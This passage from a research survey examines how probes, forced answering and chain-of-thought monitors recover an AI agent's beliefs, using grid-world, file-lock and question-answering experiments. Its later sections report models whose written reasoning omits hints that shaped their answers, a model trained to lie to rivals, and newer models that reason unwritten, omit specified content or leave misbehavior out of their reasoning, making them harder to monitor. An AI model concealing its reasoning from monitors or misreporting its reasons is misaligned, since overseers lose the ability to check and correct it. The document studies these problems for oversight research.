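If the decoded map is what the agent believes, it should help explain the agent's mistakes, because a move that is wrong on the true grid might be right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues took the most probable cells for the agent and the goal, computed the best moves on the decoded map, and compared them with the agent's actual moves.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Truly suboptimal moves that were optimal on the map |
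|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a failure to pursue the goal, can account for a substantial fraction of the agent's mistakes.

But the true grid predicted the agent's moves better than the map did at every size. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the map, 86.6% on 7×7 grids and 61.1% on 15×15 grids were optimal on the true grid. Combining these rates, about nine moves in 100 on 7×7 grids were optimal only on the true grid, and about one was optimal only on the map. On 15×15 grids, there were about 13 of each. So the map did no better than the true grid even on the largest grids, where the agent made the most mistakes. We would expect this if many of the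 map's errors came from the probe and not from the agent.

Some matches must also arise by chance, since there are only four moves. In open space, two of the four are optimal when the goal is diagonally across from the agent. A map that puts the agent or the goal in the wrong cell will make some bad moves look good, whether or not the agent shares the error. In the mazes with the most walls, where there are fewer good moves, only 37.4% of the agent's mistakes were optimal on the map. The rate was 88.4% in grids with few walls, but the agent made few mistakes there. To measure the effect of chance, researchers could add random errors of the same size to the true grids and count how many of the agent's mistakes become optimal. Only a rate above this chance level would be evidence that the agent shared the map's errors.

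Using a single cell for the agent and another for the goal also discards the probabilities that make the map resemble a belief state. On a poster about the study, Arghal and colleagues consider the three, five or ten most probable positions instead, and the decoded maps then account for more of the agent's moves. But allowing more positions also lets more moves count as optimal, so some increase would occur even if the extra positions were unrelated to the agent's beliefs. In the paper, they call scoring moves against every combination of candidate cells "a rather loose evaluation". A stricter method would average over the positions, weighted by probability, and pick one best move.

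### Editing the activations

An agent's moves can match a map without the map influencing them. To test for influence, Arghal and colleagues used patching, or copying activations from one run into another. They made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. For each pair, they copied activations between the two runs at the tokens of the whole grid, at only the changed cells, or at the tokens they had probed before and after reasoning.

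Copying a single layer's activations never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, including attempts at layer 15 on the tokens just before the reasoning, where the probe had found its map. Copying all layers at once always changed the move. Doing this at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't reveal a separate internal map. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers. The model may also attend to the grid in the prompt while it reasons, in which case the decoded map could be a by-product that has little effect on the move.

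### The agent could see everything

The experiment's main limitation is that nothing in the grid was hidden. As in the file-lock task, the ideal posterior had no uncertainty, and the agent didn't have to remember earlier grids because the prompt showed the current one at every step. The decoded map therefore largely reflects the prompt. It shows how much of that text can be recovered from three later tokens, and its errors come from the model misreading the prompt or the probe misreading the activations. The check that Sobotka and colleagues used wouldn't help, because a program given the raw prompt could reproduce the grid perfectly.

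Arghal and colleagues chose this setting to keep failures of memory and exploration out of a study about goals. They had also tried covering the grid with fog, which cleared permanently around the agent as it moved. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither raising the reasoning effort nor keeping the earlier reasoning in the history helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked and entered known dead ends. The researchers left the foggy grids for future work and did not probe for beliefs about the hidden cells.

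Probing is more informative when the text doesn't state the current situation outright. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained versions of Gemma-2-9B to write plans for puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which an arm stacks blocks one at a time. Some versions saw only the starting arrangement, the goal and the list of moves, so the text never described the arrangement partway through a plan. The researchers trained linear probes at a random point in each plan to predict facts such as whether one block was on top of another. The probes recovered some of these facts but not all, so the models must have carried some information about how the moves had changed the arrangement. Here too, though, a correct belief would contain no uncertainty.

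## How can a probe be accurate and still misstate what the agent believes?

A probe trained on an environment's records estimates the true state from the agent's activations, and its estimate can differ from the agent's own.

### What the probe learns

Training usually minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Take all the cases in which the activations look the same to the probe, and let $q$ be the share of them in which the file really was locked. If the probe gives "locked" a probability of $p$ in each of these cases, its average loss is

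$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is smallest when $p=q$. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the output therefore approaches

$$P(\text{true state} \mid \text{activations})$$

An accurate probe's output is what an outside observer should conclude from the activations if they know how often each situation occurs in the training data. The agent doesn't know those frequencies and may treat the same information differently.

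Imagine an agent in the file-lock task that reads the opening list of locked files and ignores every later announcement that a lock has flipped. Its activations encode only the last lock value written in the prompt, and it acts as if certain of that value. For beta.log the value is "locked", so the agent never touches the file. The probe's output for such files depends on how many of them have since been unlocked in the training data:

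| Files since unlocked | Probe's probability of "locked" | Probe's best guess is right | Agent is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |

The agent's activations and behavior are the same in all three rows. In the second row, the probe's output indicates doubt that the agent doesn't have, and in the third it indicates the opposite of the agent's view. The probe is also more accurate in the third row than in the second. A calibration check wouldn't expose this problem, because 70% of the files the probe rates at 0.70 are locked. A better check is to retrain the probe on data with a different share of flipped locks. If its output for the same activations changes, that output partly reflects the training data.

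A probe can also make an agent look more rational than it is. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem treats a single growl as proof of where the tiger is, and its activations record which side the growl came from. A probe trained on the tiger's true position will output 0.85, which is the ideal posterior. The agent will look like a careful Bayesian, even though the probe learned the 0.85 from its training labels.

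A probe's uncertainty, often measured as the entropy of its output, can come from reading the wrong layer or having too little training data, as well as from the agent's own uncertainty. To measure the agent's uncertainty, researchers need to compare the probe with something the agent does, such as how much it will give up for another look. Even then, signals of confidence may disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, while the calibrated probabilities of the answer tokens tracked correctness.

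### Labels that always agree

A probe can also learn the wrong thing when two facts always go together in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one.

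Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game with reinforcement learning until it gave rivals the false answer in every test. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random case of "1" above a random case of "0", so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still distinguished "1" from "0". Someone who took the first probe for a truth probe might miss this and conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

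The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also includes the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore presents the result as showing what a probe can decode, not what the model believes.

The same confusion could easily arise with an agent. A competent agent nearly always leaves locked files alone, so a probe trained on its runs to detect whether a file is locked might instead detect whether the agent plans to leave the file alone. The remedy is to add runs in which the two differ, for example by telling the agent to leave some unlocked files alone.

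To tell whether a probe tracks belief or truth, we need runs in which the agent is wrong and an independent sign of what it believed. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) used whether a model retracted its answer as that sign. The probes tended to classify answers the models kept as correct and answers they retracted as incorrect, even where this didn't match the facts. Steering the models towards "correct" or "incorrect" also changed how often they retracted. *Not One Belief* found something similar in dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, where the output of a fixed probe changed with the answer the model kept. So a probe can follow the model rather than the facts when the two differ, but a test set in which they never differ can't show this.

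Researchers who compare prompts or versions of a model must also choose whether to train a new probe for each condition or use the same probe throughout. Jayabahu tried both on 14 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival conversations and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both scored perfectly on ally conversations. An apparent change in an agent's beliefs may therefore result from retraining the probe.

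### Did the probe or the prompt supply the answer?

A flexible probe may also work out the answer itself, for example by counting lock flips that the agent never counted. The usual safeguard is a control task, such as training the same kind of probe on random labels. *Reasoning Theater* reports that a probe combining information from many tokens predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers with 88% accuracy, while the same probe trained on random labels reached 28%. This gap makes it unlikely that the probe succeeded by memorizing examples. It is weaker evidence that the probe didn't work out the answers itself, because random labels contain no pattern to infer, and a probe able to count flips could still fail on them.

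Testing on held-out states helps more. Researchers could train the probe on runs with up to three flips per file and test it on runs with six or seven. If the agent's activations contain the current lock value in a stable form, the number of flips shouldn't matter much. A probe that had learned its own rule for one, two and three flips would probably fail.

The prompt may also contain enough information to predict the label without the agent. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences from processes with four hidden states, much as Shai and colleagues had done with three. A linear probe recovered the correct Bayesian beliefs with an $R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on how much the tokens revealed about the hidden state. But the probe did about as well on an untrained transformer, and a probe that saw only the last four tokens, with no transformer,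 did at least as well in every setting. In the middle setting, the average divergence from the correct belief was 0.0246 for the trained transformer, 0.0247 for the untrained one and 0.0114 for the four tokens.

This shows that accurate decoding of a Bayesian belief is weak evidence that a model has learned to compute one. It doesn't overturn the result of Shai and colleagues, in which the fractal emerged gradually during training.

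A text-only baseline can also be too powerful to be useful, because a program that replays the whole history can match even a perfect probe. The most informative baseline is a shortcut the agent might be using, such as the last lock value written in the prompt. Researchers can test the probe on runs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Whose belief is it?

An agent's prompt often contains other people's beliefs. A user might say that beta.log is unlocked when the agent has just seen that it is locked. To reply sensibly, the agent may need to represent both views, and a probe could pick up the user's instead of the agent's.

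Models represent the beliefs of characters in stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Many heads contained information about what an all-knowing observer would believe. Most were no better than a baseline at predicting what the main character believed, but a group in the middle layers reached more than 80% accuracy. A researcher who chose heads by how well they tracked the facts could therefore miss the character's beliefs.

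In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for a small set of directions in the activations that controlled which color the model gave when they asked about Anna's belief. The same directions had 87% to 95% as much effect on its answers about the real cup, depending on the model. A separate set of directions, at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered with Anna's color or the real one. Someone who decoded only the first set could find "blue" without learning who thought the cup was blue.

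Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell whether a color word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. In one of the models, the probe was right every time, so the activations at the color word contained this distinction. But the directions that controlled the color in the answer did not depend on which clause the word came from.

A probe's result can also depend on when it is applied. In the stories that *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* examined, the model retrieved the object's state only when a question called for it. A probe applied before the question might therefore find the information needed to work out a character's belief, but not the belief itself.

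An agent can also be playing a role, so its statements may not reflect its own view. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They then used truth probes to score false claims the figure would have believed, on a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the figure 98% of the time, but raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended such claims 14% of the time. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, raised the scores by 0.12 and the defense rate to 62%.

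The second method changed the model's behavior far more than it changed the probe's output. Perhaps the model had learned to defend claims it still represented as false. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, so they might have missed a change in belief.

Even when an agent represents a statement from its own point of view, it may not believe it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system can represent the same proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition. For example, an agent that plans to unlock beta.log may represent "beta.log is unlocked" as its goal while knowing that the file is locked.

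To check whether a probe has found the agent's own belief, researchers can set up cases in which the user's claim, the agent's goal and the agent's evidence all point to different states. They can then edit the decoded representation and see whether the agent acts as it would if it had changed its mind. If only its answers about the user change, the probe has found the agent's representation of the user.

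### Four criteria for a belief

Philosophers have tried to say what a representation needs to count as a belief, beyond predicting the truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree.

A probe is accurate if the beliefs it decodes are mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. True beliefs can help explain the model's success. But other properties, such as being widely accepted, correlate with truth in any practical dataset, so an accurate probe may be tracking one of those instead. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, using datasets without negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

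Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. The probabilities of "beta.log is locked" and "beta.log is not locked" should add up to one, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change the belief. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true, but many things other than the agent's beliefs are coherent. For example, a probe that tracked what most people in the West believe would largely pass the test.

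Uniformity means the same way of decoding works across different subjects. Without it, a probe developed on statements whose truth researchers know would be of little use on other statements. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement and cite evidence that the direction for truth can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

The last criterion, use, means that the model relies on the representation as one would rely on a belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend something else. This is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. A deceptive model would also benefit from true beliefs, but would say different things because of them.

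These criteria would catch some of the errors in the file-lock example, but not all. Suppose 80% of the locks have flipped since the prompt last gave their value, whichever value that was. Editing the activations towards what the probe labels "locked" would make the agent treat the file as unlocked, so a test of use would show that the probe's labels are the reverse of what the agent believes. If only 30% had flipped, the edit would work as expected, and the probe could meet all four criteria to a reasonable degree while still giving 0.70 for an agent that was certain.

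Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing the first criterion, accuracy, with reasonableness, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test in a model trained on much of the internet. It is much easier to test for an agent in a small simulated environment, because the experimenter can often calculate the ideal posterior. In the Tiger problem, for example, a good reasoner should be confident in a false belief after hearing two misleading growls. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, but for an agent in a POMDP, Bayes' rule gives a standard for each step.

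Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the four criteria, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports the use criterion. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for individual heads especially encouraging. They conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts.

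These findings support the idea that models represent some statements as true and use that information, but they don't show what an agent believes about its surroundings at a given step. A model may have a reliable direction for "true" and still, in the middle of a task, have no representation of whether beta.log is locked. The moderate coherence matters more if researchers want probabilities, because incoherent outputs can't all be degrees of belief from a single probability distribution.

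### Belief as a pattern in behavior

In another tradition, belief doesn't require an inner representation of this kind. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its information and purposes. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage gives a mathematical version of this idea. If an agent's preferences between gambles are sufficiently coherent, it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution. We can call that distribution the agent's belief.

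Bryan Wilder, in a blog post on the psychology of language models, defends a view along these lines. Wilder argues that we need some standard of rationality to attribute beliefs at all, because strange enough beliefs and preferences could explain any behavior. One such standard is that an agent's belief should summarize all of its information about the hidden state. If $b$ is the belief, $s$ the true state and $a$ the action, then

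$$\Pr(a \mid b, s) = \Pr(a \mid b)$$

For example, across all runs of the Tiger problem in which an agent's estimated belief is 0.85 for "left", the agent should open the right-hand door equally often whether the tiger is really on the left or the right. If it opens that door more often when the tiger is on the left, it must have information that the estimate leaves out. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting conditions like this on simple decision tasks.

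Researchers could apply the same test to a probe's output, but it would detect missing information and not a wrong probability. In the file-lock example, the agent behaves the same way whether or not the lock has flipped, so the probe would pass while reporting 0.70 instead of near certainty.

On the behavioral view, estimating a belief means fitting probabilities and preferences to many choices. An experimenter could vary the penalties for moving a locked file and for checking the lock, then look for the probability of the file being locked that best explains when the agent checks. A probe would be useful only to the extent that it helped predict those choices. If the choices followed no consistent pattern, there would be no belief to find, however well the probe performed.

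If beliefs are inner representations, an agent could have a belief and fail to act on it. The probe's reading of "locked" might be correct even when the agent moves the file, and researchers would look for where that information stopped affecting the agent's behavior. Someone who judges beliefs by behavior would first check whether the agent treats the file as locked in other situations. If it never does, they would reject the probe's reading.

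Chalmers traces this disagreement to the 1970s, when Donald Davidson tried to work out a person's beliefs from behavior alone, while David Lewis allowed any physical fact about the person as evidence. In many current theories, the content of a mental state depends on both the information it carries and how the system uses it. Probing mainly measures the information, and researchers need interventions to test how the system uses it.

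Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside models partly because there was so little behavior to study. They wrote in 2024 that language models don't plan for the long term and have few ways to affect the world. This is a weaker reason to neglect behavior now that agents carry out long tasks and their actions have consequences. But behavior alone gives an estimate only when the agent faces a choice that reveals what it believes, and an agent may take many steps between such choices. A probe can give an estimate at every step. Researchers could combine the two by training a probe to predict how the agent will act when the stakes change. The probe's labels would then come from the agent's choices instead of the true state.

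## What does the written chain of thought show about the agent's belief?

An agent in the file-lock task may write "beta.log is locked again" before it chooses a command. That sentence states a belief about the file that researchers can read without a probe. But the model may have been able to give the same answer long before it wrote the sentence, and it may also rely on information it never writes down. To find out how often either happens, researchers compare the chain of thought with other signs of what the model would answer at the same point.

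Most of these experiments use exam questions. The belief they study is how strongly the model favors each possible answer, and the facts don't change while it reasons. The results therefore apply only loosely to an agent in a changing environment.

### Three ways to follow an answer through the reasoning

The simplest method is to give the reasoning so far to another language model, called a monitor, and ask which answer the original model seems to favor. The monitor has access only to the text. A monitor that is good at the task may work out the answer itself and wrongly attribute that answer to the original model.

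Forced answering means cutting the model's reasoning short and making it answer immediately. In the file-lock task, an experimenter could stop the agent halfway, add the words "beta.log is currently", and compare the probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. These probabilities reflect what the model can quickly compute from the text so far, even if it has not stated a conclusion. But the interruption creates a situation the model would not have reached by itself, and may produce an answer that played no part in its earlier computation.

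A probe leaves the run undisturbed. An ordinary linear probe reads the activations at one token, while an attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far. In its simplest form, it computes

$$z_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i\,a_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{k\cdot a_i}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{k\cdot a_j}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation vector at token $i$. Training sets the vector $k$, which determines how much each token counts. A linear classifier then turns $z_t$ into a probability for each answer. The probe can find an answer that the model recorded at any earlier token but, like other flexible probes, it may also work out the answer itself.

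Forced answering and probing can disagree even when both work well. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the commitment $\pi_t$, the probability that an answer forced at step $t$ is correct, from the verdict $\Phi_t$, the probability that the final answer will be correct. On average, the verdict can't be expected to rise or fall, because a good forecast already includes any improvement that someone could predict. The commitment can have a predictable drift,

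$$b_t=\mathbb{E}[\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t\mid \mathcal{F}_t]$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything the model has written so far. Halfway through a long calculation, a model that is good at arithmetic has a low commitment and a high verdict. An attention probe trained on the model's final answers forecasts where the reasoning will end, so it could succeed before the model is able to give the answer.

### Easy questions and hard ones

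In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues applied all three methods to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of questions on 57 subjects that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question had four options. The monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favor an answer. The attention probes were trained to predict the answer the model eventually gave, whether or not it was correct.

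On the recall questions, the probes and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could do so only later. On the science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working the question out. To measure this, they plotted each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning and took the average difference in slope between the monitor's curve and each of the others:

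| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's text and activations changed together on the science questions. GPT-OSS-120B showed a smaller difference between the two question sets, so a model's text may still lag behind its activations on hard questions.

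A score near zero also doesn't mean the text is informative. If a probe were right 90% of the time throughout and the monitor never found an answer, both curves would be flat and the score would be zero. The results also depend on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it to treat a review of the options as neutral and to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, so a less cautious monitor might have found some answers sooner.

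Whether a question is easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained to imitate R1. On the same recall questions, a probe's accuracy on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. At the start of the reasoning, probes predicted the answers of larger models more accurately.

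R1's probes were also well calibrated. Their confidence closely matched how often they were right, even on the science questions, which they had not seen in training. GPT-OSS-120B's probes were overconfident on those questions. Stopping R1's reasoning on recall questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens, and the probe's answers kept 97% of the model's original accuracy. The probe therefore predicts R1's answers well, but its 95% confidence need not match R1's own.

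### Experiments that found no early answer

Baram Sosis found much less in the earlier experiments reported in *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*. Sosis tested five Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning, on simple arithmetic questions with three options. None reached 50% accuracy without a chain of thought, but all except the smallest exceeded 75% with one.

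Sosis sampled ten new continuations from the end of each sentence. When the original reasoning had reached the right answer, nearly all the continuations did too, wherever they started, except in the smallest model. The outcome was therefore predictable in principle, and the verdict, in the sense used above, was high from the beginning. But the commitment stayed low until the end. When Sosis cut the reasoning off 60% to 80% of the way through and added "The answer is", the models did little better than at the start. Linear probes on single tokens also stayed near chance until the model had calculated the number.

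A bias toward certain answer letters largely explains one apparent sign of models settling on an answer. Sosis trained probes to predict the forced answers instead of the final ones, and the probes' outputs split into two groups that came together abruptly partway through the reasoning. The letter the models chose most often sometimes depended on how many sentences they had written, and the probes had learned this pattern. The effect largely disappeared once Sosis balanced the data.

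*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reports a similar failure with a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, on 500 two-option questions. The reasoning averaged 260 tokens. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The post suggests that the answer might be spread across the text and that a probe with attention might find it.

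The results for R1 support that suggestion, because the attention probe succeeded on the recall questions, where a linear probe on single tokens averaged only 32% accuracy. But a single token can be enough if it comes at the right place. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes at the last token before the reasoning starts and concluded that models often determine their answer by that point.

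A null result from a single-token probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no answer yet. But this limitation doesn't explain all of Sosis's findings, because forced answers, which can use every earlier token, also failed to match the final answers early on. Those small models probably had no answer until they did the arithmetic. On the CommonsenseQA questions, where reasoning barely improved accuracy, forced answers matched the final ones earlier. The linear probes did even worse there than on arithmetic, so the information was available to the model but not to the probe.

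### Is an early answer only a first guess?

An answer that researchers can decode early in the reasoning may be a first guess, which the model then checks. If the check confirms the guess, the decoded answer stays the same throughout. The same pattern would appear if the reasoning were performative, meaning that the model had already decided and the reasoning did nothing.

In 215 of R1's 522 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. One of these questions asked what people meant by "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. That is a lot of text for a simple check, but the trace alone can't show whether R1 would have changed its answer if it had found a problem.

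Reasoning can still change R1's answer after the probe decodes that answer with high confidence. In another trace, R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3, and it initially favored the answer for Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's output changed with it.

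Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a sudden realization. R1 produced 0.020 of these per step in the highly confident traces and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Such steps were thus about twice as common when the probe was less confident, which doesn't establish the abstract's claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. Harder questions could also cause both the lower confidence and the extra reconsideration, even if no single "wait" marks a change of mind.

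To check the timing, the researchers looked for shifts of at least 20% in the probe's leading answer within ten steps of these moments. R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as at other times on recall questions, but not on the science questions. In GPT-OSS-120B, the words tended to come before the shift. Changing the window size or the threshold changed the results substantially. So a written change of mind is some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but it doesn't reliably show when the model's belief changed.

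Arithmetic gives clearer evidence that an early answer can be provisional. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once it answers correctly every time it is made to answer from that point on. Models could often answer correctly right after the prompt, but then lost that ability partway through the reasoning and became committed only near the end. The paper concludes that the early information is "available to a diagnostic", which is a weaker claim than saying the model has settled on an answer.

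### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on mathematics, logic and science questions. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence $i$, they define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest increase,

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,(p_i-p_{i-1})$$

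In GPT-OSS-20B, this increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer tended to arrive in a single jump. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the questions, compared with only 13% to 23% for Gemma-4-26B. In a grid world, Okcu and colleagues found that an agent's preferred action settled a median of 49% of the way through.

Before the boundary, many traces contained confident guesses that the model later revised. Different traces for the same problem tended to share the same wrong guesses, which suggests the guesses were real intermediate hypotheses and not noise from the interruption. After the boundary, the forced answer almost always matched the final one, even though the model often kept hedging and rechecking.

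Scalena and colleagues tested the boundary by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept the full text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% of the answers stayed the same. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%, respectively.

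The comparison favors the later text, because the model could still read an intact solution above the errors. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The model must therefore use some of the text after the boundary, and a later check could in principle overturn its answer, although checks seldom did so in the original traces. Scalena and colleagues caution against concluding that the later reasoning is useless. They also note that forced answering pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

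They find that the boundary's position depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task, which seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*. But they excluded every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. That removes the easiest questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the widest gap between the text and the activations.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether a decodable answer affects the output by removing the direction for the answer token from the activations at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one reasoning task. The direction matters, but removing it may only prevent the model from writing that token. A better test for an agent would be to give it reasoning written for a different history and see whether its action fits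 that history or its actual one.

### What the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought can also omit something that influenced the model's answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the answer.

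Models trained to reason are more likely to mention what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reinforcement learning at first made the models more likely to mention hints, but the improvement leveled off.

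These experiments mostly concern the reasons for an answer, and a model can misreport its reasons while stating its answer correctly. Suppose an agent believes beta.log is unlocked because it read that in an old script comment, but writes that the file must be unlocked because its lock has flipped twice. The text states the agent's belief correctly but gives the wrong source for it. Someone who relied on the explanation would expect the agent to change its mind after a third flip, but it might not.

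Boppana and colleagues suggest that omissions follow from how developers train these models. Training rewards relevant and accurate reasoning indirectly, because such reasoning helps produce a good final answer, but nothing rewards a model for saying early that it is already confident. An agent that doesn't mention a fact may therefore be unaware of it, or may know it but have no need to write it down.

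### Visible reasoning in late 2026

The chain of thought is still useful for oversight. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform those that see only a model's actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. However, recent models don't need to write down as much of their reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI reported on two abilities that could make the chain of thought less informative: solving problems without it and controlling what it contains. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over the written reasoning.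 The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. If that link holds, the decline doesn't depend on anyone training models to hide their thoughts. Ordinary progress in pretraining would be enough.

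The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view from its tests of new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often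 models do this without instructions.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra support this. According to its system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning does.

This makes it harder to infer an agent's beliefs from what it leaves unwritten. Working out whether beta.log is locked after five flips takes far less computation than solving a 40-minute competition problem. If a weak model writes nothing about the flips, it probably hasn't counted them, but a strong model may have. Success on mathematics doesn't prove that a model tracks its surroundings without writing about them, so researchers still have to test for this with forced answers or probes.

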